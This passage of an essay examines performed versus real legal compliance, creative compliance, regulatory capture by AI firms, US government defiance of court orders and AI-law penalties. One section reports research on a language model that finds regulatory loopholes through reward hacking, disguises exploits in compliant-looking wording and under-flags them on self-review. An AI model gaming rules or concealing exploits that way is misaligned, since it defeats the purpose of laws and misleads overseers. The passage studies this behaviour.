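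Some judges did check how employers applied their policies. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company said it had refused a woman promotion under its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained, and that her promotion would not have broken it.

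Internal structures sometimes work, too. Krieger and colleagues cite research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who found that employers appointed more women and minority managers when they had concrete goals and were held to account for meeting them. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. The legal incentive to have such structures extends well beyond employment. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that American environmental, securities and health care law reduce a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure. However, she finds little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct.

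If a judge deciding whether a frontier developer had been careful reasoned as the judge in *Leopold* did, the existence of a safety framework would count in the developer's favour, however large the gaps in it. SB 53 offers some protection against this because it requires the developer to follow its framework, so a court can compare the framework with the developer's conduct.

### Keeping the wording and defeating the purpose

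Symbolic compliance works best where a rule is vague, while precise rules encourage creative compliance, which means following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) draws on her research with Christopher Whelan into the "orphan subsidiary", a British accounting device of the 1980s.

British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts, so that investors could see the finances of the whole group. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. Suppose that A wants to borrow heavily without showing the debt. It sets up B, takes half the shares and gives the other half to its bank. Each appoints half the directors, so B does not legally count as A's subsidiary. But A's directors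 have two votes each and the bank's have one, so A controls every decision that B makes while keeping B's debts out of its own accounts. Well-known companies routinely used arrangements like this until Parliament adopted a broader definition in 1989, based on who actually exercised control.

Closing one loophole often just leads firms to use another. British employers pay national insurance, a tax on wages, and some financial firms avoided it by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to anything traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange.

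McBarnet sees a particular difficulty for enforcement here, because a regulator can't punish a company for non-compliance until it has defeated the company's argument that it complied. The company may have a leading barrister's opinion supporting that argument. Even if the argument fails in court, having made it usually protects the company from accusations of fraud. She has called this "fraud insurance". In these cases legal analysis is part of the scheme, and the critics' complaint about respectability is entirely justified.

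She describes creative lawyers looking for gaps in the law, exemptions, and rigid definitions that a client can restructure itself to fit. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) sort possible responses to the European Union's AI Act in much the same way. A company might arrange its business to fall outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. They call this "avoision", conduct that defeats a law's purpose without being unlawful.

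Avoision can be hard to distinguish from ordinary obedience. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip with slower connections, and the government tightened the rules a year later. The A800 had complied with the original rule, which had made it somewhat worse than the chip it replaced. Officials still concluded that it defeated the purpose of the limits they had chosen.

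### Ordinary law beside unchecked power

So far the powerful actor has worked through the courts, but Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, described a government that could step outside them. In *The Dual State* (1941), he argued that Nazi Germany contained two systems. In the "normative state", courts applied statutes, enforced contracts and protected most private property, which a capitalist economy needed. In the "prerogative state", the police and the party did as they liked to anyone they treated as an enemy. The prerogative state also decided which cases were political, so the ordinary courts heard only the cases it left to them.

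In March 1938 a Berlin court gave the pastor Martin Niemöller a sentence so light that he had already served it, but the Gestapo immediately took him to a concentration camp.

This is the most serious form of the claim about stakes. The government could let honest judges decide contract disputes because it could take away from them any case it cared about. Fraenkel argues that having respectable courts for ordinary cases also helped the regime function.

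The theory applies elsewhere only if someone can take a case out of the law's reach and nobody else can challenge that decision. Showing that some powerful people escape the law is not enough. A company can't do this alone, however rich, though a government might do it for one. The AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses of AI, which puts some important conduct beyond its rules. But a legislature voted for that exclusion in public, other laws still apply to those uses, and people can dispute the exclusion's limits in court, an opportunity Niemöller did not have.

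### The argument applied to AI companies

Legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, applies the performance argument to AI and extends it. He describes two stages. In the first, which he calls "venture legalism", companies use the law to secure quick returns at the edge of what it allows. His example is taking text and images from the internet to train models. Copyright holders and the companies disagree about whether this is legal, but the law can at least in principle settle the dispute. In the second stage, AI systems act independently of the people who built them. The systems are not legal persons and don't fear punishment, so Veitch thinks the categories "legal" and "illegal" no longer apply to what they do. Technology companies have a reputation for acting first and obtaining approval later, but Veitch thinks AI reverses this order, which he describes as "legal first,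 a-legal later".

He also argues that law was never the protection people take it for. Until the 1990s, English law let a husband rape his wife, yet almost everyone believed England was under the rule of law. More generally, he says, equal legal rights hide large inequalities and make them look legitimate. He concludes that neither law nor democracy can hold the power of AI to account, and that authoritarian states will do no better.

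Veitch compares regulating an autonomous AI to reading a criminal statute to a horse, but the law on horses is addressed to their owners. Courts have long made people pay for damage done by animals and machines that nobody could punish, and AI systems also have companies that build, run and profit from them. Veitch can reply that those companies will lose control of their systems. That is a serious prediction about technology, but it doesn't follow from the concept of law.

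The example of marital rape can also be used against Veitch's argument, because English law did change while keeping private property and individual rights. Veitch anticipates this objection and answers that controlling AI would mean giving up the legal foundations of capitalism, but he doesn't show why. Capitalist countries already restrict what owners may do through product liability and competition law.

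In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) study how AI companies influence the rules meant for them. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and used these and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and hyping technology. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. After efforts to influence public debate and research, the most common category was "elusion of law", which includes both disregarding a law and reading it in a self-serving way.

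These counts are weak evidence of how common capture is. The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. The coding was also difficult. On their first reading, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. When a company is said to have "misinterpreted" a law, a court might agree with the company's interpretation.

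Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether any of these tactics changed a regulation. The study supports the premise that AI companies try to shape and escape rules in many ways, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency and still recommend lawsuits, along with independent audits, journalism and labour organising.

Governments can also perform compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that 14 of the European Union's 27 member states had named no national authority under the AI Act by the relevant deadline. In those countries, some of the Act's duties existed before there was an office to check compliance with them.

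### When loopholes become cheap to find

Creative compliance has mostly belonged to those who can pay for clever lawyers, but AI may change that. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model would find legal loopholes without being asked to. The paper starts from reward hacking, a known problem in which models find ways to score well that defeat the purpose of the task. It often arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results. A regulation also sets measurable conditions that only partly capture what its drafters wanted, so a model trained to do well under one might learn to exploit it.

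The researchers built 72 simulated settings. For 32, they took real rules that had been amended to close loopholes and removed the amendments. They invented loopholes for another 20, then rewrote those as stories set in imaginary worlds to make the remaining 20. They trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. It received the rules and a description of how its results would be scored, then wrote a plan. A second model predicted what the plan would lead to and scored it.

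After each round, the system added a rule against each successful exploit, and the model had to try again. A plan that broke one of these added rules earned nothing. A valid plan earned half a point, or a full point if it beat the best result so far, plus up to one more point for its rank among the plans written alongside it.

In the 32 historical settings, the trained model found exploits matching an average of 61.25% of the real amendments. One setting was the American law on generic medicines. A brand-name manufacturer could delay a cheaper rival for 30 months by suing it, and some obtained several delays in a row. The model's first discovery matched this loophole, which Congress closed in 2003. Its later discoveries matched a practice that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then practices that Congress had debated but not yet prohibited.

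The same model without extra training reached 53.75% when the researchers let it write as many plans, so most of that 61.25% does not come from the training. In the imaginary worlds, the version without extra training did better than the trained one, with 60.6% against 52.1%. Four other models, trained in the same way, recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments. The historical loopholes were on the public record, so the models may have read about some of them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the trained model still found about half of the loopholes the researchers had invented.

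The model's response to new rules is more troubling. The researchers continued the training for 100 rounds in five of the settings. Scores peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes, and some later plans used the same trick in language that looked more compliant. The added rules often banned particular wording or behaviour but left the underlying opportunity in place, as the British government did before the fine wine. Raising the penalties in the scoring up to twentyfold delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

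The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused requests to get a good score. When asked to review its own plans, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

The experiment has no real court, regulator or opposing lawyer, and a program wrote the added rules, so it can't show how a careful legislature would fare or how much damage such plans would do. Liu and colleagues also did not test the strongest commercial models. Since a small model could find loopholes, the ability is probably already widespread, and the best models are likely better at it.

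Who gains from cheap legal advice depends on how lawmakers respond. Much law works only because avoiding it costs more than obeying it. A small landlord doesn't hire a tax barrister, but cheap advice would give them options that only large companies used to have. A legislature also publishes its rules and may take years to amend them, while people looking for a way round them work in private, need only one gap, and can adopt new tools without a procurement process. If many of them present plausible but different arguments at once, a court that considers each on its merits will fall behind.

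Lawmakers also have advantages, and theirs may be greater. They decide what counts as compliance. They can check a draft with the same models before anyone else sees it, and in a dangerous field they can require companies to get permission before acting. A rich government can also spend more on this than almost any company. But legislatures and agencies must change how they work to use these advantages, while those they regulate benefit if nothing changes. Frontier developers are in an especially strong position because they usually have their newest models before their regulators do.

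### Does legal analysis lend respectability?

Finally, the critics argued that analysing the conduct of the powerful in legal terms makes it look respectable. The English historian E. P. Thompson gave the best-known reply in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), a study of the Black Act of 1723. The Act made dozens of offences punishable by death, including hunting deer in disguise. Thompson, a Marxist, found that the Whig government had used the law much as a Marxist would expect, to protect the property of the rich. But he denied that law was only a tool of class power. He argued that law can make rulers look just only if people believe it is fair, and that they will stop believing this if the courts never decide against the rulers. Trubek's *Complexity and Contradiction in the Legal Order* quotes Thompson as writing that legal forms "imposed, again and again, inhibitions upon the actions of the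 rulers."

If Thompson is right, the last two steps of the performance argument are hard to reconcile. Legal analysis can't make the powerful look much more respectable unless people believe that law sometimes restrains them. Over time, people will believe this only if it sometimes does, which requires the powerful to lose occasionally.

But a few defeats over small matters could be enough to sustain the belief for a long time, which brings back the claim about stakes. Edelman's evidence is also a problem for Thompson, because federal judges, who are not easy to fool about law, accepted policies that restrained nobody. Thompson's argument is convincing about a whole legal system over a long period, but it doesn't show that a particular policy, or a particular company's safety framework, restrains anyone.

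Legal analysis is sometimes useless at the time because nobody will act on it, but it can become useful later. After Chile's 1973 coup, lawyers working with the Catholic Church filed thousands of habeas corpus petitions for people the military government had detained. The courts rejected nearly all of them. A critic could have said at the time that the lawyers were helping a dictatorship pretend it had working courts, and would have been partly right. But the files survived, and after the dictatorship ended in 1990, a truth commission and prosecutors used them.

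Calling a legal analysis useless means predicting that no later court, election or government will make it useful, which is hard to do with confidence. Remembering only Chile, and forgetting the records that nobody ever opened, leads to the opposite mistake of expecting too much. An analysis written for the future is more likely to be useful if it preserves evidence that would otherwise disappear, states exactly which rule the actor broke, and reaches people outside the actor's control before the deadline for bringing a case. It still does not help someone who is in a cell while it is being written, and it is a poor substitute for a strike or boycott that could work immediately.

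Who asked for the legal analysis also matters. An opinion that a company commissions to show that its conduct is arguably lawful serves as the insurance McBarnet describes. An outsider's account of a breach, with the evidence attached, gives other people something to act on. The critics are right far more often about commissioned opinions than about outsiders' accounts.

### Telling real compliance from performed compliance

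The best evidence that an actor is really complying with any legal constraint is something it gave up to comply. For a frontier developer, that would be a release it delayed or restricted because its safety framework required it to, despite good commercial reasons to go ahead. Loosening the framework shortly before a release that would have breached it is evidence against real compliance, although companies sometimes have honest reasons to revise an early document.

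The compliance office's power also helps show whether compliance is real. Many of the equal opportunity offices that Edelman studied could not overrule a manager. An outsider can ask whether the office has ever stopped anything, whom it reports to, and what happened to the people who complained to it. Complaints should bypass the person accused, which they did not in *Leopold*. If a company with thousands of employees receives no complaints, its employees may be afraid to complain.

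The history of a rule inside the company can also help. The employer in *McDowell* had often ignored its policy and mentioned it only once it had a complaint to answer. A policy is more likely to be genuine if the company applies it to its senior people at times when nobody is suing. If a company moves to another loophole as soon as a regulator closes one, as the payers of bonuses did, its earlier compliance with the wording was probably never meant to serve the rule's purpose. A company that regularly pays well above the usual amount to settle its weakest cases may be protecting a rule that it doesn't want a court to examine.

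Companies can learn to stage any of these signs once they know someone is looking for them. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions software by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, a test its programmers had not expected.

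## What happens when a government disobeys its courts?

A court that catches a company pretending to comply can fine it, and marshals will collect the money if necessary. But when the government disobeys, the court has to rely on those same marshals, who work for the Department of Justice, part of the executive branch. The best-documented recent test is the United States since January 2025, when Donald Trump's second term began. Opponents have filed more than 700 lawsuits against the administration's policies, judges have put their complaints in writing, and a careful earlier study provides a baseline.

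### Contempt findings without penalties

Contempt of court is a court's finding that someone has disobeyed its order. A judge can fine or jail the offender until they obey, make them compensate anyone harmed by the disobedience, or punish them for past disobedience. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, investigated how often judges use these powers against federal agencies. Few published appeal decisions address the question, so his team also searched trial-court opinions, docket sheets and briefs. Among more than 12,000 search results, they found over 650 opinions that seriously considered contempt against an agency, and 67 in which a court found an agency in contempt. In docket sheets going back to about 1990, they found 15 more contempt findings and about one request for such a finding per week.

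Most of the disobedience was undramatic. It was most common when a court ordered an agency to do something, such as write a regulation, and the agency kept asking for more time. The judge could rarely tell whether the agency was short of staff or stalling. One judge spent six years getting the health department to send Medicare recipients clearer notices when it refused them benefits.

Judges were willing to find agencies in contempt, but higher courts almost never let them punish the agencies for it. On thirteen occasions judges tried to fine an agency or set a schedule of fines, and higher courts or other supervising bodies blocked them, sometimes with only hours to spare. The exceptions were three tiny fines that nobody appealed. Higher courts also kept officials out of jail. They usually relied on reasons specific to the case and avoided deciding whether a court may punish a federal agency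 at all, so the threat of punishment formally remained. Large private corporations get no such protection, and Parrillo notes that federal courts have repeatedly imposed enormous contempt fines on them.

Officials mostly obeyed anyway. Parrillo argues that this is because the communities where they live and work share a strong norm that officials comply with court orders, so a contempt finding shames them. He quotes a 1985 report that found senior managers at the Environmental Protection Agency took the possibility of contempt "quite seriously and personally", although it was an empty threat.

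A court can easily shame an official, but shame affects the official only if the people whose opinion the official values also think it disgraceful to disobey a judge. An official whose colleagues and voters consider the judge partisan may even gain from a contempt finding. Courts were also unprepared for open defiance because officials had obeyed them for so long. Parrillo knew of no president who had openly defied a court order since 1865, so judges had seldom needed to find out whether an agency would pay a large fine or whether the marshals would arrest the head of a department.

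### Counting disobedience since 2025

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) is an Associated Press report on a review of hundreds of pages of court records. The legal website Just Security has kept updating its catalogue of cases, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025). Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases* summarises an earlier count that the Washington Post made in July 2025.

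| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | First 15 months | Lawsuits in which a district judge ruled that the government was violating an order | 31, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked it |
| Just Security | January 2025 to March 2026 | Cases in which a court expressed concern about noncompliance | 34 |
| Washington Post | January to mid-July 2025 | Lawsuits in which the government faced accusations of defying or frustrating the courts | 57 of 165 with a substantive ruling against it |
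| Just Security | To June 2026 | Noncompliance in individual immigration detention cases | At least 740 |

The Post's rate, about 35%, is nearly three times the Associated Press's, mainly because the Post counted accusations, while the Associated Press required a judge's ruling. The Post also counted slow answers and misstatements of fact, as The Independent's *What order?* describes. The Associated Press divided by a larger number of lawsuits, around 250, some of which had produced only a temporary block.

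Just Security's 34 cases and the Associated Press's 31 are close in number, but the two totals count different things. Just Security's include one in which the judge was "deeply troubled" by the government's conduct but made no contempt finding, and a murder prosecution in which Justice Department staff commented publicly after the judge had told them not to.

One in eight is the best of these figures for lawsuits about policy, but it could be too low, because judges can rule only on violations that somebody brings to court, or too high, because higher courts later sided with the government in many of the 31. The government also may not have fully obeyed in the other seven out of eight.

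Most of the known violations are in immigration detention, where people file individual habeas corpus petitions asking a judge to release them or give them a bond hearing. The Associated Press separately counted more than 250 lapses there, ranging from unreturned property to people still locked up after their release dates. In Minnesota, where the administration had sent 3,000 immigration agents, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz listed 96 orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had violated in 74 cases in January 2026. Schiltz, a George W. Bush appointee, warned that busy judges had compiled the list in a hurry and that it probably left out many violations.

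Some of this was disorganisation. Schiltz said the government's lawyers had "struggled mightily" to get the orders obeyed without adequate resources. The lack of resources excuses the lawyers more than their superiors, who chose how many agents to send and how many lawyers to assign. An agency that detains people faster than it can process their release orders has in effect decided to tolerate some disobedience.

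Scholars and former judges told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations of court orders in the full terms of other recent presidents. Their recollections probably understate the number, since Parrillo found a lot of quiet foot-dragging, and judges had found the Obama administration in breach of orders on offshore drilling and immigration. But Parrillo's searches turned up only 82 contempt findings, almost all since 1945. The totals aren't directly comparable, because a ruling that the government has violated an order is easier to get than a finding of contempt. Even so, judges finding violations in 31 lawsuits in 15 months, and in hundreds of detention cases besides, is a sharp break from the past.

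### The deportation flights

In March 2025 the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to send Venezuelan men it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador. On March 15 James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, temporarily barred the transfers and said any planes in the air must turn around. Two planes already in the air continued to El Salvador, according to JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations*. The men spent four months in the prison, where their lawyers say guards regularly beat them.

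The government denies that it disobeyed. Its lawyers argued that the written order, issued after the spoken one, barred only removing people from the United States, and that the men on the planes had already left.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court set Boasberg's order aside because the men had brought their case in the wrong place. Boasberg reasoned that this did not excuse disobeying the order while it was in force, and found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt. The appeals court has since changed direction several times:

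- In August 2025 a panel of three judges threw out the probable-cause finding by two votes to one. According to All Rise News, the inquiry survived because the two judges in the majority could not agree on whether to dismiss it.
- In November the full court declined by eight votes to three to restore the finding. As Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) explains, several judges added that Boasberg could still resume his inquiry.
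- On April 14, 2026, another panel ordered him to stop, again by two to one. The majority called the inquiry a "clear abuse of discretion" and, in words that KRDO quotes, "a legal dead end".
- On June 22 the full court vacated that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, as Eakin (2026), in *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*, reported.
- On September 29 the full court heard three hours of argument. Most of the judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026), but they did not indicate when they would rule.

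So the April decision, which many headlines reported as the end of the inquiry, stood for about ten weeks.

Boasberg had planned to hear two witnesses, Justice Department lawyer Drew Ensign and former department lawyer Erez Reuveni. Reuveni, a whistleblower, had alleged that officials planned to defy the courts, and he named Emil Bove, then a senior official at the department and now a federal judge. Bove denied advising anyone to violate an order. The government asked the appeals court to block the testimony. Judge Michelle Childs wrote in a dissent, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be ‘Abuse’*, that finding out whether facts support a charge "is not a vindictive or retaliatory exercise". Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, goes further, arguing that the April panel effectively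 condoned a plan by senior officials to disable judicial review.

The government has said that Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, was responsible for deciding to transfer the men. By September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*, it was arguing that Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and leave everyone else alone. The government also says that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job. Judges do usually leave that to prosecutors, and a judge who investigates contempt of his own order is in an awkward position, but here the prosecutors work for the department whose officials are under suspicion.

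The case resembles those in Parrillo's study, with a trial judge pressing for consequences and higher courts repeatedly finding reasons for delay. Eighteen months after the flights, the courts were still arguing about whether a judge could ask who had made the decision. Even a conviction might go unpunished, because a president can pardon criminal contempt. A president cannot pardon civil contempt, which pressures people to obey, but civil contempt generally requires an order still in force, and the Supreme Court had set this one aside.

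### The government's defence

A White House spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning." He argued that if they were defying orders everywhere, they would be losing those appeals.

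The government has often won on appeal. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, an appeals court or the Supreme Court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the disobedience, or both. In December 2025, for example, Judge Sunshine Sykes in California ruled against a policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official insisted that the ruling was not binding, and the government kept denying people a chance of release. Sykes issued an angry second ruling in February. An appeals court blocked it in March because she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide.

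The government's view of Sykes's authority was at least partly right. But it had acted on that view before any higher court agreed, and Schiltz had restated to ICE the ordinary rule that a party follows an order until a court overturns it. Promising to obey "lawful" rulings commits the government to very little if officials decide for themselves which ones are lawful. A win on appeal is also poor evidence of earlier compliance, since higher courts can rule for the government without deciding whether it obeyed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in a dissent that the Court "closes its eyes to noncompliance".

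Chamberlain's argument still has some force against the claim that court orders mean nothing to this administration, because officials who believed that wouldn't spend months asking higher courts to lift the orders.

Defenders can also point out that Democratic presidents appointed 22 of the judges who found violations and Republicans only 7. That imbalance might reflect bias, or Democratic appointees may hear more of these cases because plaintiffs choose where to sue and prefer friendly courts. Some of the harshest findings come from Republican appointees. In September 2026 Judge Stephanie Gallagher, a Trump appointee, held the government in contempt for sending an asylum seeker to El Salvador in violation of three court orders. According to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026), the man had flown back voluntarily in August after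 a first wrongful deportation and submitted to detention before the government deported him again.

### Orders the government obeyed

The Trump administration has obeyed some rulings that seriously damaged its interests. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers statute Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Trump had called tariffs essential to the country, but the government stopped collecting these within days, although this exposed it to refund claims of well over $100 billion. He also lost the power to threaten any country with an unlimited tariff overnight under that statute. On the day of the ruling, he announced a replacement under a different law, which caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. The replacement considerably reduced what he lost by obeying the court, but he still gave up the version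 he wanted because of the ruling.

The Trump administration first evaded the courts over its National Guard deployments, then obeyed them. In October 2025 a judge temporarily barred it from using Oregon's Guard in Portland, and it turned to the California and Texas Guards instead. The judge called this a "direct contravention" of the order. In December the Supreme Court refused to let the administration deploy the Guard in Illinois, and just over a week later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

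The government complied more grudgingly in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador despite an order protecting him from removal there. The Supreme Court told the government in April 2025 to facilitate his return. The government brought him back in June, after what the trial judge described as "defiance and foot-dragging", and then prosecuted him. Just Security's *Confrontation in Court* (2026) cites public outcry as a probable reason for his return.

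Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits the Associated Press identified. In others, they did only part of what the judge had ordered or found another way to do what the judge had forbidden. Judge William Smith, another Bush appointee, had barred the government from making states' disaster relief conditional on their cooperation with immigration policy. The government kept the condition on some grants but added that it would apply only if a higher court overturned the order. Smith called this "ham-handed". After a judge blocked the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, officials declined to request the bureau's funding. The judge saw this as another attempt to achieve what she had prohibited.

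These methods resemble the creative compliance that companies practise, and the money may be gone by the time a judge has ruled on each one. A judge in Washington State permanently barred the Education Department from discontinuing grants for school mental health staff, and the department responded with new rules that initially limited funding to six months. The department says her order allowed this. Before she had ruled on that argument, school districts, including one in Eureka, California, had sent layoff notices or cut positions.

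### Judges stop believing the government

American courts have long given the executive branch a "presumption of regularity". Unless there is clear evidence otherwise, judges assume that officials did their duty properly and acted for the reasons they gave. A judge who believes an official's account has less reason to demand documents or testimony from the government.

Judges have been withdrawing this trust. By March 2026 Just Security had listed 90 cases in which courts distrusted what the government told them, not counting at least 150 about immigration detention. ProPublica found more than 40 cases in which judges who criticised the department's lawyers mentioned the presumption, which had rarely come up before. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui wrote that "trust that had been earned over generations has been lost in weeks." In *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the president's attempt to remove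 a governor of the Federal Reserve, the Supreme Court affirmed that judges may examine whether a president's stated reason is a pretext (Goodman and Morganstein-Foley, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*). In November 2026 a federal judge barred a Justice Department lawyer from appearing again in a case and began reviewing the conduct of others. The judge described a "deliberate attempt to mislead the court" (Goodman and Miller, 2026, *Judge Bars DOJ Attorney from Appearing in Case*).

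This is a real reputational penalty, the kind that theories of self-enforcing limits rely on, but it often falls on the wrong people. An official who misleads a judge benefits immediately, while the penalty falls mostly on other government lawyers in later cases, including honest ones. An administration that expects to leave office in a few years has little reason to protect a reputation that its successors will need.

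Ordering senior officials to testify makes them answer personally for what their agencies do. When ICE kept Juan Tobay Robles in detention after a judge had ordered his release, Judge Schiltz ordered ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, to appear in three days and explain why he should not be held in contempt. Schiltz promised to cancel the hearing if ICE released Tobay Robles, and ICE released him within hours. In an earlier case about mass firings, a judge required testimony from Charles Ezell, the acting head of the government's personnel office, who had sworn that he never ordered agencies to carry out the firings. The government withdrew Ezell's statement rather than let him testify, and the judge ruled against the government.

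Just Security, which recommends this tactic, acknowledges that these are only two cases and that they could have other explanations. Lyons may have released one man simply to avoid a trip to Minneapolis. Still, an official who would lose little if the agency were fined may not want to answer questions under oath, where lying is a crime.

Parrillo's norm of compliance seems to have survived unevenly. Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the president could ignore court orders, and Trump has called for Boasberg's impeachment. In court, though, the government's lawyers keep affirming the norm. Brett Shumate, who argued the flights case for the government, told the appeals court that complying with orders was "the right thing to do" and insisted that the government had done so. His denial that the government broke the norm suggests that officials still care about it.

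The norm is probably strongest among career lawyers, and many of them are leaving. Reuveni is a former government lawyer, and the head of the civil division whom Schiltz named in his order has resigned. If the people most easily shamed by a contempt finding leave first, shame will have less effect on those who remain, even if nobody changes their mind about whether officials should obey courts.

### Whose orders does the government ignore?

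The costly rulings that the government obeyed came from the Supreme Court, while the violations the Associated Press reported were of district judges' orders. Officials may simply respect the Supreme Court more, but they also have other reasons to obey it. Its decisions are widely publicized, and because they can't be appealed, an official who ignores one can't claim to be waiting for a more favorable ruling. The Court has also often ruled for the administration, which therefore has a reason to preserve the Court's authority.

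Compliance also depends on the kind of order, though not only on how complicated it is. Parrillo's study found that agencies struggled most when a court required them to do something complicated, but releasing a detainee is simple, and ICE has still failed to do it on time in many cases. Orders about detention and deportation are easy to disobey because the government physically holds the person, there are too many cases for the public to follow, and a deportation can be over before a judge hears of it. Tariffs, by contrast, depend on importers paying. If the government had kept demanding them after February 2026, thousands of businesses with lawyers and a Supreme Court judgment in their favour could have refused or sued.

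Who suffers probably also matters. Tariffs hurt businesses across the country, many of them owned by Trump's own supporters. The men on the planes were foreigners whom the government called gang members, and most voters had no reason to think they would be next. Weingast's theory predicts that a ruler will get away with a breach in this situation. Abrego Garcia is a partial exception, since his case became famous and strangers took it up.

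The counts don't show how much each of these things contributes. Courts issue so many immigration orders that there would be many violations even if officials treated every order alike. Disobedience also harms citizens, since the Associated Press's 31 lawsuits include some over layoffs, foreign aid and the broadcaster Voice of America. States and large organisations can return to court each time the government tries a new version of a forbidden policy, but a detainee may already be in another country. In the class action that protected the man deported twice, the government removed at least 107 people before anyone decided their asylum claims. These people were covered by the settlement, or the government had flagged them as possibly covered.

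## When is a penalty only a price to a rich company?

Courts can make an AI developer pay a fine, which they can rarely do to a federal agency. The fine's effect depends on how it compares with what the developer gained by breaking the rule.

### The arithmetic of a breach

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's model of crime, first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view offenders have the same motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. A company that weighs only money will therefore break a rule when

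G > p × F

where G is its gain from the breach, p is the probability that it will have to pay a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires another month of testing, and skipping that month and releasing the model on time is worth $50 million. If the penalty is $1 million, the developer comes out $49 million ahead even if it is certain to pay. If the penalty is instead 3% of worldwide revenue and the developer earns $30 billion a year, it faces a $900 million penalty. Skipping the testing then loses money on average if the chance of paying exceeds 50/900, or about 5.6%.

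The formula treats a 50% chance of paying $100 million and a 5% chance of paying $1 billion as equal. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability matters more than the size, though he knew of no theory that explained why. In a company, part of the reason may be that fines often arrive years after the breach, when the executive who made the decision has left. Delay also makes the fine cheaper. If the $900 million fine is due in five years and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine costs about $560 million today, and the chance of paying has to exceed about 9%.

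Becker asked how many offences a society should permit if it wants to minimise its total loss, including the cost of police and courts. This approach is reasonable for parking violations, but it is much harder to apply where one breach could contribute to a disaster that nobody can price and no company could pay for.

### What the AI laws threaten

The table lists the maximum penalties in four laws written for frontier developers: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the European Commission's *Article 101*. For scale, the last column uses Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $185 million a day. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes the revenue figure from the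 company's filing for its stock-market listing.

| Law | Maximum penalty | How long Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
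| European Union, AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days, at the previous year's average rate |

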